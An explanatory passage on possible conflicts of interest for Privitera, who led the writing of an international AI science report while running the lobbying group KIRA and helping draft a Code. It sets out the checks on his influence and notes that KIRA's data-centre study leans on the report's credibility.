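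For most of 2024 Privitera ran an organisation that lobbied for particular AI policies while he led the writing of a report that could not recommend any. By the autumn he was also helping to draft the Code. These roles are compatible in principle, since people who know a subject well enough to summarise it usually have opinions about it, but those opinions could affect which evidence the report includes or emphasises. For example, a report that stresses how little governments know about advanced AI makes it easier to argue for an institute like the one KIRA wanted, even if the report never mentions Germany.

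The main protection was that Privitera could not decide the content alone. He worked under Bengio, and the panel and outside reviewers saw the drafts. KIRA supplied two of the 30 people, counting the Scientific Lead, on the writing side of the January 2025 report. These checks work less well against views that Privitera shared with Bengio, who had campaigned for regulation and then chaired Privitera's group on the Code. The panel was the better safeguard against those shared views because its members answered to neither of them.

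Anyone can also check the lobby register for KIRA's aims, its larger donors and the ministries that received its papers. None of the named donors is an AI developer, and KIRA says it does not lobby on behalf of clients.

The report's rules cannot govern how contributors use their credit afterwards. KIRA's data-centre study mentions on its third page that two of its authors worked on an international scientific report. No panel of governments reviewed the study's proposals on power supply or planning law, though some readers may assume they have the same backing as that report. The proposals need to be judged on the study's own evidence.
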